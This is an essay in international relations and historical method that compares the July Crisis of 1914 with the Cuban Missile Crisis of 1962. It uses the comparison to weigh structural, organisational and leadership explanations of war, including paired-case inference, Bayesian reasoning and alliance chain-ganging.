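# July 1914 and October 1962: what comparing the two crises shows about structural explanations of war

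## The two crises and the three kinds of explanation

The July Crisis of 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 were confrontations between great powers, the few states strong enough to fight one another on roughly equal terms. The July Crisis began with the murder of an Austrian archduke and ended five weeks later in the First World War. The Cuban Missile Crisis began when American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it ended in a bargain after thirteen days. Scholars who study the causes of war often compare the two. In both crises, governments had allies to support, war plans ready and little time, yet only the first led to war.

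### July 1914

Europe had six great powers in 1914. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy made up the Triple Alliance. Russia, France and Britain made up the Entente, a looser grouping in which France and Russia had a formal alliance but Britain had not promised to fight for either of them. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, belonged to neither bloc, but Russia's leaders saw their country as the protector of the Slavic peoples, including the Serbs.

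Austria-Hungary ruled many Serbs, some of them in Bosnia, which it had annexed in 1908. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and its government hoped to bring Austria-Hungary's Serbs into an enlarged state. Several men in Vienna had wanted a "reckoning" with Serbia for years, as the historian Annika Mombauer recounts in *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online).

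On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. Princip's group had trained in Belgrade and carried weapons from the Serbian state arsenal. Its helpers belonged to the Black Hand, a secret society whose members included the head of Serbian military intelligence, though the Serbian government had not sanctioned the plot. Franz Ferdinand had opposed a war with Serbia and clashed over it with Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff. The day after the murder Conrad demanded mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists and moving armies by rail to their starting positions for war.

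The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know whether Germany would support Austria-Hungary. An envoy went to Berlin on 5 July and obtained a promise of unconditional support, the "blank cheque". Two days later the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands it would almost certainly refuse. They knew Russia might enter the war. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, dissented. The government then waited more than two weeks, partly because many soldiers were on harvest leave and partly because the French president was due in St Petersburg from 21 to 23 July. Berchtold did not want the French and Russian leaders to be together when news of the demands arrived.

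The ultimatum reached the Serbian government at six in the evening on 23 July and gave it forty-eight hours to reply. Among other things, it required Serbia to dismiss officers and officials guilty of anti-Austrian propaganda and to let Austrian agents help suppress subversive movements on Serbian soil. The Serbs accepted almost all of it, but the Austrian minister in Belgrade had instructions to break off relations whatever the answer, and he did. Even the German Emperor, Wilhelm II, thought the reply removed every reason for war. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed mediation, but German leaders supported the idea only half-heartedly and the Austrians did not take it up.

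Russia began preparatory military measures early on 26 July. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and began hostilities on the 29th by bombarding Belgrade. That day Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone, and on 30 July it ordered a general mobilisation, which was directed at Germany too. Germany demanded on 31 July that Russia stand down and, when Russia did not comply, declared war on it on 1 August. German war plans called for attacking France first, through neutral territory, so German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August. Germany declared war on France on the 3rd and invaded Belgium on the 4th. Britain declared war on Germany the same day. Italy stayed neutral despite its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary.

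In July 1914, the Austro-Hungarian leaders wanted a war against Serbia and had decided in advance that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless. Most of them did not want a European war but would risk one. German leaders wanted to preserve a weakening ally and break up the Entente, and if that failed, they preferred to fight Russia before its army grew stronger. The Russian government would not let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia. French leaders wanted to keep Russia as an ally and Britain as a friend, and they pulled their troops ten kilometres back from the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor. In Britain, Grey wanted a negotiated settlement, while the cabinet was divided and feared both a German victory and a Russian one.

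Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame. Mombauer argues in 1914-1918-online that the leaders in Vienna and Berlin were more responsible than the others, because they created the crisis and the others reacted to it. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, spreads responsibility more widely. He also treats Germany as central, but he points to recent research that shows a more culpable Serbia and a more aggressive Franco-Russian alliance.

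### October 1962

By 1962 two superpowers had replaced the six great powers. The United States led the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which bound it to Canada and most of western Europe, and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact in the east. Cuba belonged to neither alliance, but Fidel Castro's revolution had made it a Soviet partner ninety miles from Florida. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy's administration had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. A covert American programme to overthrow Castro followed.

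In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Castro to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. Castro wanted them because he expected another invasion. Historians have studied Khrushchev's reasons for sixty years. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, considers five possible motives and ranks two highest, the defence of Cuba and the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles at home that could reach the United States, and placing shorter-range ones in Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads within reach of it. Khrushchev also needed a success after failed farm reforms and a stalemate over Berlin, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Morgan doubts that any single motive would have been enough.

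Kennedy wanted the missiles gone. He had publicly warned the Soviet Union on 4 September against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, opponents were calling his Cuban policy timid, and congressional elections were due in November. According to Morgan, Khrushchev knew and cared little about Kennedy's political troubles at home.

An American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. He kept the discovery secret for six days while he deliberated with advisers known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council). Soviet officials kept denying that there were any such missiles. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was in the Oval Office on 18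 October, two days after Kennedy had seen the photographs.

All the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued for an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy also leaned towards a strike at first, but he came to prefer a naval blockade, which would kill fewer people, give Khrushchev time to think and leave the other options open. On 21 October he checked once more with the general in command of the tactical air forces, who told him that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles.

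Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine". The U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* explains that a blockade legally presupposes a state of war, and that the milder word also helped to win over the Organization of American States, the regional body of the western hemisphere. The organisation endorsed the quarantine the next day. On the 24th Khrushchev called it an act of aggression and said his ships would sail on, but some turned back that day and the next. Work on the missile sites continued. American forces went to DEFCON 2, an alert level meaning that war involving the nuclear bomber and missile force was imminent.

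Late on 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Saturday 27 October was the most dangerous day. A second letter arrived, adding the condition that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. A U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Over eastern Cuba a Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down another U-2, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, although Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on such flights. Kennedy had said earlier that he would answer a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, but he now decided against it. His advisers continued preparing for an attack on Cuba within days.

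That evening Kennedy replied to the first letter and accepted its terms, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Khrushchev announced on the morning of 28 October that the Soviet Union would dismantle its missiles in Cuba and take them home. Kennedy ended the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw a set of bombers.

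### Situation, routines, people

Any explanation of why one crisis ended in war and the other did not implies that the outcome would have been different if some earlier condition had been different. The strict version of this claim is a necessary-condition counterfactual, which has the form "had X been absent, Y would not have happened." Explanations of war fall into three broad families, depending on what X is.

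A structural explanation holds that the situation, meaning the distribution of power, the alliances and the available weapons, would have led almost any competent leaders to the same outcome. On this view, war would still have come in 1914 if someone else of ordinary ability had been in the Kaiser's or the Tsar's place, but it might not have come if the situation had been different.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz is the usual representative of this view. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority with a monopoly of legitimate force stands above states. Each state has to protect itself, but the steps it takes look threatening to its neighbours, who arm or seek allies in turn. Relations can therefore become tense and hostile even among governments that want only to be safe. Waltz writes that the theory explains why war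 has recurred over the centuries but not why any particular war broke out, which requires looking at the characters and circumstances of the case. His notion of structure covers only anarchy and the number of great powers, and he counts nuclear weapons as a feature of the states themselves. Most structural accounts of 1914 are looser on both points. They try to explain the particular war, and they treat weapons and alliances as part of the situation.

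An organisational explanation attributes the outcome to standing routines rather than to a deliberate choice by anyone at the top. Armies, navies and ministries work from habit and from plans drawn up long beforehand. The counterfactual keeps the great powers and their leaders the same but gives them different plans, such as a detailed German plan for fighting Russia alone. Graham Allison made this kind of explanation famous with his work on the 1962 crisis. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) argued that a government is a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors, and that treating it as a single rational decision-maker is a mistake. *Essence of Decision* (1971), the book that grew out of the paper, develops the idea that a government's behaviour can be the output of its organisations' procedures.

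Some historians see the two crises differently. The U.S. State Department's historians write that the White House and the Kremlin handled the 1962 crisis with relatively little input from their bureaucracies. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* (2011), argues that small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war in 1914, based on calculations of national interest.

If Herwig is right, a leadership explanation is worth considering. It holds that other people in office, or other choices by the same people, would have changed the outcome. The archduke is an obvious example, since he had restrained moves toward war with Serbia until he was murdered. Richard Ned Lebow is the scholar most closely associated with this kind of explanation, though his claim covers more than personalities. Lebow (2009) argues that counterfactuals can show that the First World War was contingent, meaning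 that it depended on events and decisions that could easily have gone differently.

These kinds of explanation overlap, and much serious work combines them. The political scientist Jack Levy used rational choice theory to analyse the decisions of July 1914. He concluded that the structure of power and alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems had already made war probable by the day of the assassination. Leaders had limited room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. His explanation is mostly structural, but it leaves a small role for leadership.

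Critics of structural explanations use the missile crisis as a counterexample. Structural accounts of 1914 tend to list features such as binding commitments to allies, distrust between rival camps, war plans ready for use and too little time to think, and conclude that together they left statesmen no way out. All of these features were present in October 1962. The danger was also real. Allison reports that Kennedy put the probability of disaster at between one in three and even. The critics argue that if such features produce war under almost any competent leaders, they should have produced it in 1962, so the difference must lie in what Kennedy and Khrushchev did. A defender of the structural view can answer that the list omits the two conditions that mattered most. In 1962 there were two great powers instead of six, and both had nuclear weapons. Waltz credits these two conditions with preventing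 war between the superpowers.

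## How much two cases can prove

Scholars who cite the missile crisis against structural accounts of 1914 rely on what John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called the method of difference. The method compares a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not, where the two are alike in every circumstance but one. If that circumstance is present only where the effect occurs, it must be the cause or an indispensable part of the cause. The method appeals to people who have only two cases because it requires no more than that.

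Political scientists call this kind of comparison the most-similar-cases design. *Case Studies* (Levy 2008) describes it as choosing cases that ended differently but are alike on nearly every possible cause. The researcher then rules out whatever the cases share, because something present in both cannot explain why they ended differently. For 1914 and 1962, this means ruling out alliances, distrust, war plans and time pressure, which leaves what the leaders did.

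### What the method demands

Mill did not think anyone could use the method of difference on whole nations. To prove that tariffs enrich a country, he argued, one would need two countries alike in natural advantages, people, habits, laws and institutions, with a protective tariff in only one of them. Mill thought it absurd to expect such a pair, partly because two countries alike in every other respect would also have the same commercial policy. If their policies differ, some other difference between the countries must have caused them to differ.

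If Kennedy was more cautious than the leaders of 1914, nuclear weapons were probably one reason. In that case, the difference in leadership is partly an effect of the difference in weapons, and comparing the two outcomes cannot separate their effects.

Ruling out factors that both cases share is also risky because causes can work in combination. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon gives a chemical example in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004). Permanganate and oxalic acid form carbon dioxide when mixed, but neither does so alone. A student who had oxalic acid in two flasks and permanganate in only one would see gas in one flask, but she would be wrong to rule out the acid just because both flasks contained it. Alliances might likewise have been essential to the war in 1914 and harmless in 1962, when some other necessary factor was missing.

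It takes many cases to work out from observation alone which combinations of causes produce an outcome. *Paired comparisons* (2008), a post on the blog Understanding Society, says that five candidate causes could require up to 32 cases, one for each pattern of presence and absence. Scholars have proposed at least seven causes for these crises: alliances, shifting power, first-move advantages, military routines, beliefs about the opponent, stress and leadership. By the same calculation, seven causes would require up to 128 cases.

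The political scientist Jason Seawright, in *Beyond Mill* (2018), writes the requirement down as an equation. Call the suspected cause the treatment. Let Y₁(T) be the outcome of case 1 with the treatment and Y₁(C) its outcome without. The effect of the treatment in case 1 is then

Y₁(T) − Y₁(C).

Measuring the effect of incautious leadership in July 1914 would require comparing the actual outcome with the outcome under leaders as careful as Kennedy and Khrushchev. Nobody can observe the second outcome, because July 1914 happened only once, so a paired comparison uses the outcome of October 1962 instead. The resulting estimate is right only if careful leaders in 1914 would have produced the same outcome as in 1962. A structural theorist denies that they would have, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

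Seawright argues that dismissing the effects of the other differences between the cases as small will persuade only people who already believe that the favoured cause was the biggest one. He tries the method on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard, who share a country, a class and most of their politics, but still finds too many differences to say why one is more open about his politics than the other. July 1914 and October 1962 are much less alike than these two men are.

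| | July 1914 | October 1962 | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust between rival camps | Triple Alliance against Entente | NATO against Warsaw Pact | Yes |
| Commitments to allies | Germany backed Austria-Hungary; France backed Russia; Britain was free to choose | Both superpowers led alliances, but Cuba belonged to neither | Partly |
| Prepared war plans | Mobilisation by rail; Germany planned to attack France first | Air strike on Cuba, then invasion | Partly: Kennedy also had the blockade |
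| Time pressure | Serbia had 48 hours to reply | Work on the missile sites continued, but Kennedy first had six days to deliberate in secret | Partly |
| Length | 38 days from the murder to Britain's entry, 13 from the ultimatum | 13 days from Kennedy's briefing to Khrushchev's announcement | Partly |
| Communications | Telegrams and ambassadors | Letters and ambassadors, plus broadcasts and aerial photographs | Partly |
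| Number of great powers | Six | Two superpowers | No |
| Nuclear weapons | None | On both sides | No |
| Type of dispute | A great power wanted a war against a small neighbour | A superpower wanted weapons removed from a small neighbour | No |

Only the distrust is clearly common to both crises. The row on length depends on the starting point chosen, since the July Crisis lasted either three times as long as the missile crisis or exactly as long. The type of dispute gets less attention than the number of powers or the weapons, but it may matter as much. Khrushchev could give Kennedy what he wanted by shipping the missiles home, while Serbia had nothing comparable to offer leaders in Vienna who wanted a war.

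### What a peaceful outcome can refute

The two cases can still count against some claims, depending on how strong the claims are. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, sort causes by their logical relation to the outcome. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome, and a necessary condition is one without which the outcome would not have happened. A contributing factor is weaker than either, because it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice, but the outcome could have happened without it.

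Levy points out that a single case can refute the claim that a condition is sufficient for an outcome, if the condition was present, the outcome did not occur and both were measured correctly. October 1962 therefore refutes the claim that alliances, distrust, war plans and time pressure are together sufficient for war.

The missile crisis can refute a structural explanation of war only if all the conditions in that explanation were present in 1962. Goertz and Levy quote the historian Charles Maier's summary of the usual explanation of 1914, which attributes the war to the hopeless instability of the Habsburg empire, the rigid structure of the opposing alliances and the pull of military preparations. The first factor was missing in 1962, when no crumbling empire was fighting for its survival. The missile crisis therefore doesn't refute the claim that Maier's three factors were jointly sufficient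 for war.

Nor can a peaceful case refute a claim of necessity. That would take a war that broke out without the supposedly necessary condition. Levy's chapter in the same book lists several such conditions for 1914, which form a chain:

1. German leaders assumed that Britain would stay neutral in the early stages of a continental war. Without this assumption they would not have supported Austria-Hungary.
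2. Without German support, Austria-Hungary would not have taken major military action against Serbia.
3. Without Russian intervention, the war would have stayed local.
4. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, believed that a partial mobilisation would not lead to a general war. Otherwise he would not have pushed for it.
5. Without some form of Russian mobilisation, Germany would not have mobilised.

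If any step in the chain had failed, the world war would not have happened. A war that depends on several steps can look less inevitable than any one of them. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

The historian Paul Schroeder took the opposite view, calling the war "massively overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If several sets of conditions were each sufficient, the war would still have happened without any one of them. Goertz and Levy suggest that both views can be partly right. Many rivalries may have made Europe prone to war, so that no single one was needed, while the war's outbreak depended on a few particular decisions.

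Most structural explanations are probabilistic, so a counterexample does not necessarily refute them. Sekhon shows this with a dispute over the sociologist Theda Skocpol's claim linking social revolutions to foreign threats. Her critic Barbara Geddes found eight cases in Latin America in which a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only one of the eight, Bolivia, had a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without such a defeat. Defeat was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for revolution, but it could still have made revolution more likely.

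Sekhon then compared the rates and found that revolution followed one defeat in eight, but occurred in only about one in eighteen twenty-year periods without a defeat, even on a count that kept the number of those periods low. Geddes' counterexamples were therefore compatible with the idea that defeat makes revolution more likely, though Sekhon does not claim that so small a sample settles the matter. Nobody can calculate such rates for 1914 and 1962, because there is only one case of each kind.

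### Weighing one war and one peace

Probabilistic claims can gain or lose support even when no single case can refute them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence on one view ÷ its probability on the other).

The evidence is a war in 1914 and no war in 1962. A strict determinist might put the chance of war at 0.95 in both crises, while someone who thinks such crises could go either way might put it at 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how strongly two cases can support one view over the other.

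| View | Chance of war in 1914 | Chance of war in 1962 | Probability of the actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict determinism | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| Moderate structural view | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Contingent view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| War unlikely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Structural view with weaker pressures in 1962 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

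The record favours the contingent view over strict determinism by 0.25 to 0.0475, or about 5 to 1. Someone who began undecided should now be about 84 per cent confident in the contingent view, while someone who began at nine to one for determinism should still be about 63 per cent confident in determinism.

Few structural theorists are strict determinists, though. Against the moderate structural view, the ratio is only 0.25 to 0.16, or about 1.6 to 1, which would move an undecided person to 61 per cent. One war and one peace are also equally likely whether the chance of war in such crises is 0.8 or 0.2, so the record cannot show whether they usually end in war or usually do not.

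All of this assumes that the pressures in 1962 were as strong as in 1914. If they were weaker, the evidence against the structural view shrinks quickly. A structural theorist who puts the chance of war at 0.8 in 1914 needs to lower it only to 0.69 in 1962 for the ratio to fall to 1 to 1. At 0.3, the record favours the structural view by more than 2 to 1. Because anyone can rescue a theory by adjusting the numbers after seeing the result, the lower figure needs a justification apart from the outcome, such as the fear of nuclear retaliation. Whether that fear justifies a lower figure is a question about weapons and power that the two outcomes cannot settle.

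The two crises were also not quite independent, because Kennedy had read about 1914 and worried about repeating it, so multiplying the probabilities gives only an approximation.

### Luck in 1962

The missile crisis ended peacefully, but it could have ended differently. Recent histories, by Morgan's account, tend to treat the crisis as both a lucky escape and a near-catastrophe. Kennedy put the risk of disaster at one in three or higher. If it was one in three, a peaceful ending was more likely than not, but it is weak evidence that such crises are safe. Three crises with that risk would have a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one war.

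How the crisis unfolded may tell us more than how it ended. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares the years of nuclear peace to tosses of a coin that has always landed tails. If every toss fell flat at once, the coin is probably weighted towards tails, but if some teetered on the edge first, it is less heavily weighted than the results suggest. By this reasoning, a near miss is evidence of danger even though it is recorded as peace.

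Luck may have helped keep the peace in 1962, which weakens the case of critics of structural explanations, who need that peace to show that the pressures were bearable. It also weakens the case for giving Kennedy and Khrushchev all the credit. Neither leader chose the shootdown over Cuba or the stray flight into Soviet airspace, and either incident might have set off something worse. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), warns that confidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Luck may have mattered in 1914 too. European governments had come through several crises between 1908 and 1913 without a general war, so the outcome in July 1914 may have been unlucky, and war less likely than it now appears.

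Nobody can rerun either crisis to see how easily it could have ended differently, and judgments about near misses depend partly on what people already believe. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow surveyed professional observers of world politics for their paper *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. Experts were more likely to reject the idea that an event had nearly turned out differently if they were strongly committed to a general law that explained it and preferred settled explanations. A structural theorist and a student of leadership may therefore read the same account of 27 October 1962 and disagree, in line with their theories, about how close the crisis came to war.

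### How often crises end in war

More cases would help. The International Crisis Behavior project, which political scientists began in the 1970s, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021 in its *Version 16* (2025). The dataset includes October 1962 but not July 1914, so it can supply a background rate for the comparison but not a direct check on the earlier case.

The project counts a situation as a crisis for a state when it involves a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a heightened perceived chance of military hostilities (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues 2024, *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*). Every case therefore involves threat and time pressure. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026) reports that 17 per cent of the crises since 1945 reached full-scale war, while another quarter or so involved serious clashes, a third minor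 clashes and about a quarter no violence at all. These figures are much better evidence than the missile crisis alone that threat and time pressure are not sufficient for war.

The rate varies with the kind of crisis. Rao finds that crises escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war about 61 per cent of the time when they began with a violent act, and about 19 per cent when they began with a non-violent military move. If the murder in Sarajevo counts as a violent opening and the shipment of missiles to Cuba as a non-violent military one, these rates alone give the actual pattern a probability of 0.61 × 0.81, or about 0.49. That is twice its probability under the contingent view, and the calculation does not involve the leaders' skill.

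This calculation is too rough to rely on, because serious clashes are not general wars, most crises in the data did not set great powers against each other, and all of the rates come from the nuclear age. Still, anyone who thinks that the pressures of 1914 made war 80 per cent likely is claiming that the July Crisis was far more dangerous than the typical crisis since 1945. Perceived stakes might account for some of the gap. Rao finds that 69 per cent of crises led to serious clashes or war when leaders saw a threat to their state's existence, against 37 per cent when they saw less at stake.

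Even hundreds of cases do not settle how causes combine. Beardsley and colleagues studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 to learn when opening moves lead to violence. They tested eighteen hypotheses and confirmed five. This did not surprise them, because three moves, each violent or peaceful, already make eight possible sequences, and every further condition divides the data again.

A few well-chosen extra cases can also serve as placebo tests, which *Increasing Inferential Leverage in the Comparative Method* recommends for checking whether the cases in a pair were comparable to begin with. If two crises had the same leaders or the same alliances and still ended differently, something else can change the outcome, and a researcher should hesitate to attribute the contrast between 1914 and 1962 to leaders or alliances.

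The other way to get more evidence is to look inside each crisis. The psychologist Donald Campbell once dismissed studies of single cases because they had more possible causes than observations. As Levy recounts, he later withdrew the objection because one theory can have many testable implications within a single case. In process tracing, political scientists follow a decision step by step through the records. If fear of losing an ally drove the German government in July 1914, that fear should appear in what its leaders wrote and said before they decided. If the same fear was present in Washington in 1962, the records of ExComm may show what outweighed it. Despite his doubts about paired comparison, Seawright thinks it is useful for working out why a cause has a strong effect in one setting and a weak one in another. A commitment to an ally can draw one government into a war and make another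 more careful, and researchers can use the documents to find out which it did in each crisis.

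## Alliances: when a weaker partner pulls in a great power

A great power that depends on an ally for its own safety can end up in a war it would not have started. If the ally takes a risk, perhaps against a neighbour, and it goes wrong, the great power must either fight beside the ally or lose it. Fighting may look like the better choice if losing the ally would mean facing strong enemies alone. An ally that understands this can take larger risks, because it expects help whatever it does.

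A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on. Let L be the cost of losing the ally, W the cost of a general war, and p the probability that backing the ally leads to one. If refusing support would certainly lose the ally and giving it would keep the ally, then support is cheaper as long as

p × W < L.

A government may therefore follow an ally into danger because it thinks the ally is indispensable, but also because it thinks a general war is unlikely or would be short, with light losses.

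### Chain gangs

In these terms, Waltz argues that L is high in a world of several great powers and low in a world of two. Where several powers are roughly equal, each needs its partners to balance the other side. In a crisis, the weaker or more adventurous partner tends to set the alliance's policy, because the others can't risk seeing it beaten or letting their disagreement show. His main example is 1914. The collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe, and a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia, so Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary and Russia had to follow France.

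No single ally adds much to the strength of a superpower. Waltz contrasts 1914 with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt without consulting the United States. The American government opposed them and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. It could do so because Britain and France needed American protection far more than the United States needed theirs.

In Waltz's view, one danger of a two-power system is that each side treats any gain by the other as its own loss and overreacts. He considers this a lesser evil than the miscalculations of a many-power system, because at worst it wastes money and perhaps leads to limited wars. The missile crisis suggests that overreaction can also risk a much larger war.

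In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) found a gap in Waltz's theory, which uses the same condition, a world of several great powers, to explain two opposite mistakes. Before 1914, states tied themselves to reckless allies like prisoners in a chain gang, so that when one went to war the others were pulled in. In the 1930s they passed the buck, each hoping that another would take on the burden of stopping Germany.

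Christensen and Snyder predict which mistake a government will make by adding a second condition, whether its leaders believe that attack or defence has the advantage. If they believe attack does, they fear that an ally may collapse within weeks without immediate help, so they commit fully in advance. If they believe defence does, they think they can wait while other states wear each other down. A system with only two great powers gives neither of them a reason to make either mistake.

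Most leaders greatly underestimated the strength of defence in 1914 and of attack in 1940, when France fell. Christensen and Snyder suggest that the earlier error came from memories of short wars and from armies that civilians did not control. This makes their explanation only partly structural. Any government in 1914 would have faced several great powers, but one that controlled its generals might have had less faith in attack.

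### The alliances in July 1914

Germany's war plan increased its dependence on Austria-Hungary. The Schlieffen Plan sent most of the German army against France first, leaving few German troops to face Russia in the opening weeks. Germany therefore needed a strong Austria-Hungary in the east and had to run risks to keep it strong.

French leaders had similarly come to depend on Russia. They had given Russia only lukewarm support during the Bosnian crisis of 1909, and Russia did the same for them in a dispute with Germany over Morocco in 1911. After that they thought war with Germany almost inevitable, and they worried more about having to fight it alone than about Russia dragging them into a Balkan quarrel. Some officials even thought that a war over the Balkans would be the best kind, because Russia would be sure to take part. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister and by 1914 president,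 told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also".

Russian officers at first resisted a tighter alliance and refused to attack Germany before they had finished mobilising. Around 1911 they began to fear that France would fall quickly without their help. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready, and the Germans encircled and destroyed a force of a hundred thousand men at Tannenberg.

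In his chapter of his book with Goertz, Levy describes the French leaders of July 1914 as cautious. They hoped for a negotiated settlement and tried to restrain Russia without offending it, but they would fight if Russia insisted on war. France best fits the chain-gang argument, since its leaders had no direct interest in Serbia and would still have followed their ally.

The idea that a weaker partner pulls in a great power fits Germany less well. *The “Blank Check”* (Szögyény-Marich, 1914), a telegram sent to Vienna on 5 July by the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, describes how he obtained Germany's promise of support. After reading a letter from the Austrian emperor, Wilhelm II at first declined to give a definite answer, because he foresaw "a serious complication in Europe" and wanted to consult his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The ambassador pressed him again after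 lunch, and Wilhelm promised Germany's full support, even if Austria-Hungary found itself at war with Russia. He also said that Russia was not ready to fight and that it would be regrettable to miss such a favourable moment. The chancellor agreed, and by 6 July Austria-Hungary had the promise now known as the "blank cheque".

Wilhelm was encouraging Austria-Hungary to act, so this was not a case of a reckless ally dragging him along. Levy adds that German officials repeatedly told Vienna to hurry and did their best to sabotage British and Russian proposals for mediation.

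Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, explains that German leaders wanted a political or military triumph in the Balkans. They assumed that Austria-Hungary would strike at once and present Europe with an accomplished fact. Bethmann Hollweg knew that a European war might follow but did not think it probable, which corresponds to a low p in the inequality. He also expected Britain to stay out at first, which kept W down.

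Britain could have corrected the second expectation. Its navy and the Channel protected it, so it could wait longer than France or Russia. Grey kept his position vague partly on purpose, because a clear promise to fight might deter Germany but might also encourage Russia to take more risks against Austria-Hungary. He could hardly have made such a promise anyway, because about three quarters of the Liberal ministers opposed entering a war. On 27 July five of them warned that they would resign if the cabinet decided to defend France against a German attack. Grey waited until 29 July to tell the German ambassador, without the cabinet's approval, that Britain could not stand aside from a continental war involving France.

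The warning shook Bethmann Hollweg. At 2.55 and 3.00 a.m. on 30 July he sent telegrams urging Vienna to accept mediation and the "Halt in Belgrade" plan. Austrian troops would occupy the Serbian capital, just across the border, and stop there while the other powers negotiated. He wrote that Germany would not let Vienna draw it wantonly into a world conflagration.

Berchtold answered evasively. He thought that a temporary occupation would leave the Serbian army intact and that Serbia would provoke another crisis in two or three years, when Austria-Hungary would be in a worse position to fight. His government had declared war two days earlier, after weeks of German pressure to move faster. A retreat would have damaged its reputation abroad and split its supporters at home.

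Scholars disagree about why Bethmann Hollweg changed course. Marc Trachtenberg attributes the change to news that Russia was about to mobilise part of its army, while Dale Copeland thinks the chancellor only pretended to change course so that others would be blamed. Levy compared the telegrams and sided with neither. Bethmann Hollweg had described the Russian measures as "far from meaning war", and he hinted at abandoning Austria-Hungary only after the news arrived from London.

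If Levy is right, the alliance constrained Germany less than Waltz suggests. Germany needed Austria-Hungary just as much on 30 July as on 5 July, but the expected harm from war had risen enough to make the chancellor consider abandoning his ally. He hinted at this but never explicitly threatened it. Levy thinks a threat would probably have worked even then, because Austria-Hungary did not want to fight Russia and Serbia alone.

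### Turkey, Berlin and Cuba in 1962

Alliances helped cause the missile crisis. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans feared they had fallen behind, and their allies needed reassurance that the United States could still protect them. The American government therefore stationed nuclear missiles in Europe. According to Morgan, sixty Thors went to Britain, thirty Jupiters to Italy and fifteen to Turkey.

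The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were obsolete by 1961, and American officials discussed replacing them with a submarine. But after Kennedy had a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, his advisers told him that withdrawing the missiles might look weak, so he let work on the launch sites continue. Khrushchev resented the missiles and came to believe that if he had to put up with them, Kennedy would have to put up with Soviet missiles in Cuba.

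Khrushchev also had an ally to reassure. In the spring of 1962 Castro turned against Aníbal Escalante, a leading pro-Soviet figure in Cuba, and Soviet leaders feared that China was gaining influence there. They moved Cuba ahead of Egypt in the queue for anti-aircraft missiles, and Khrushchev soon decided to send nuclear missiles as well. By mid-October about 43,000 Soviet personnel were on the island, so an American invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers. Both superpowers had taken large risks for allies they could have survived without, the overreaction Waltz expects when there are only two great powers.

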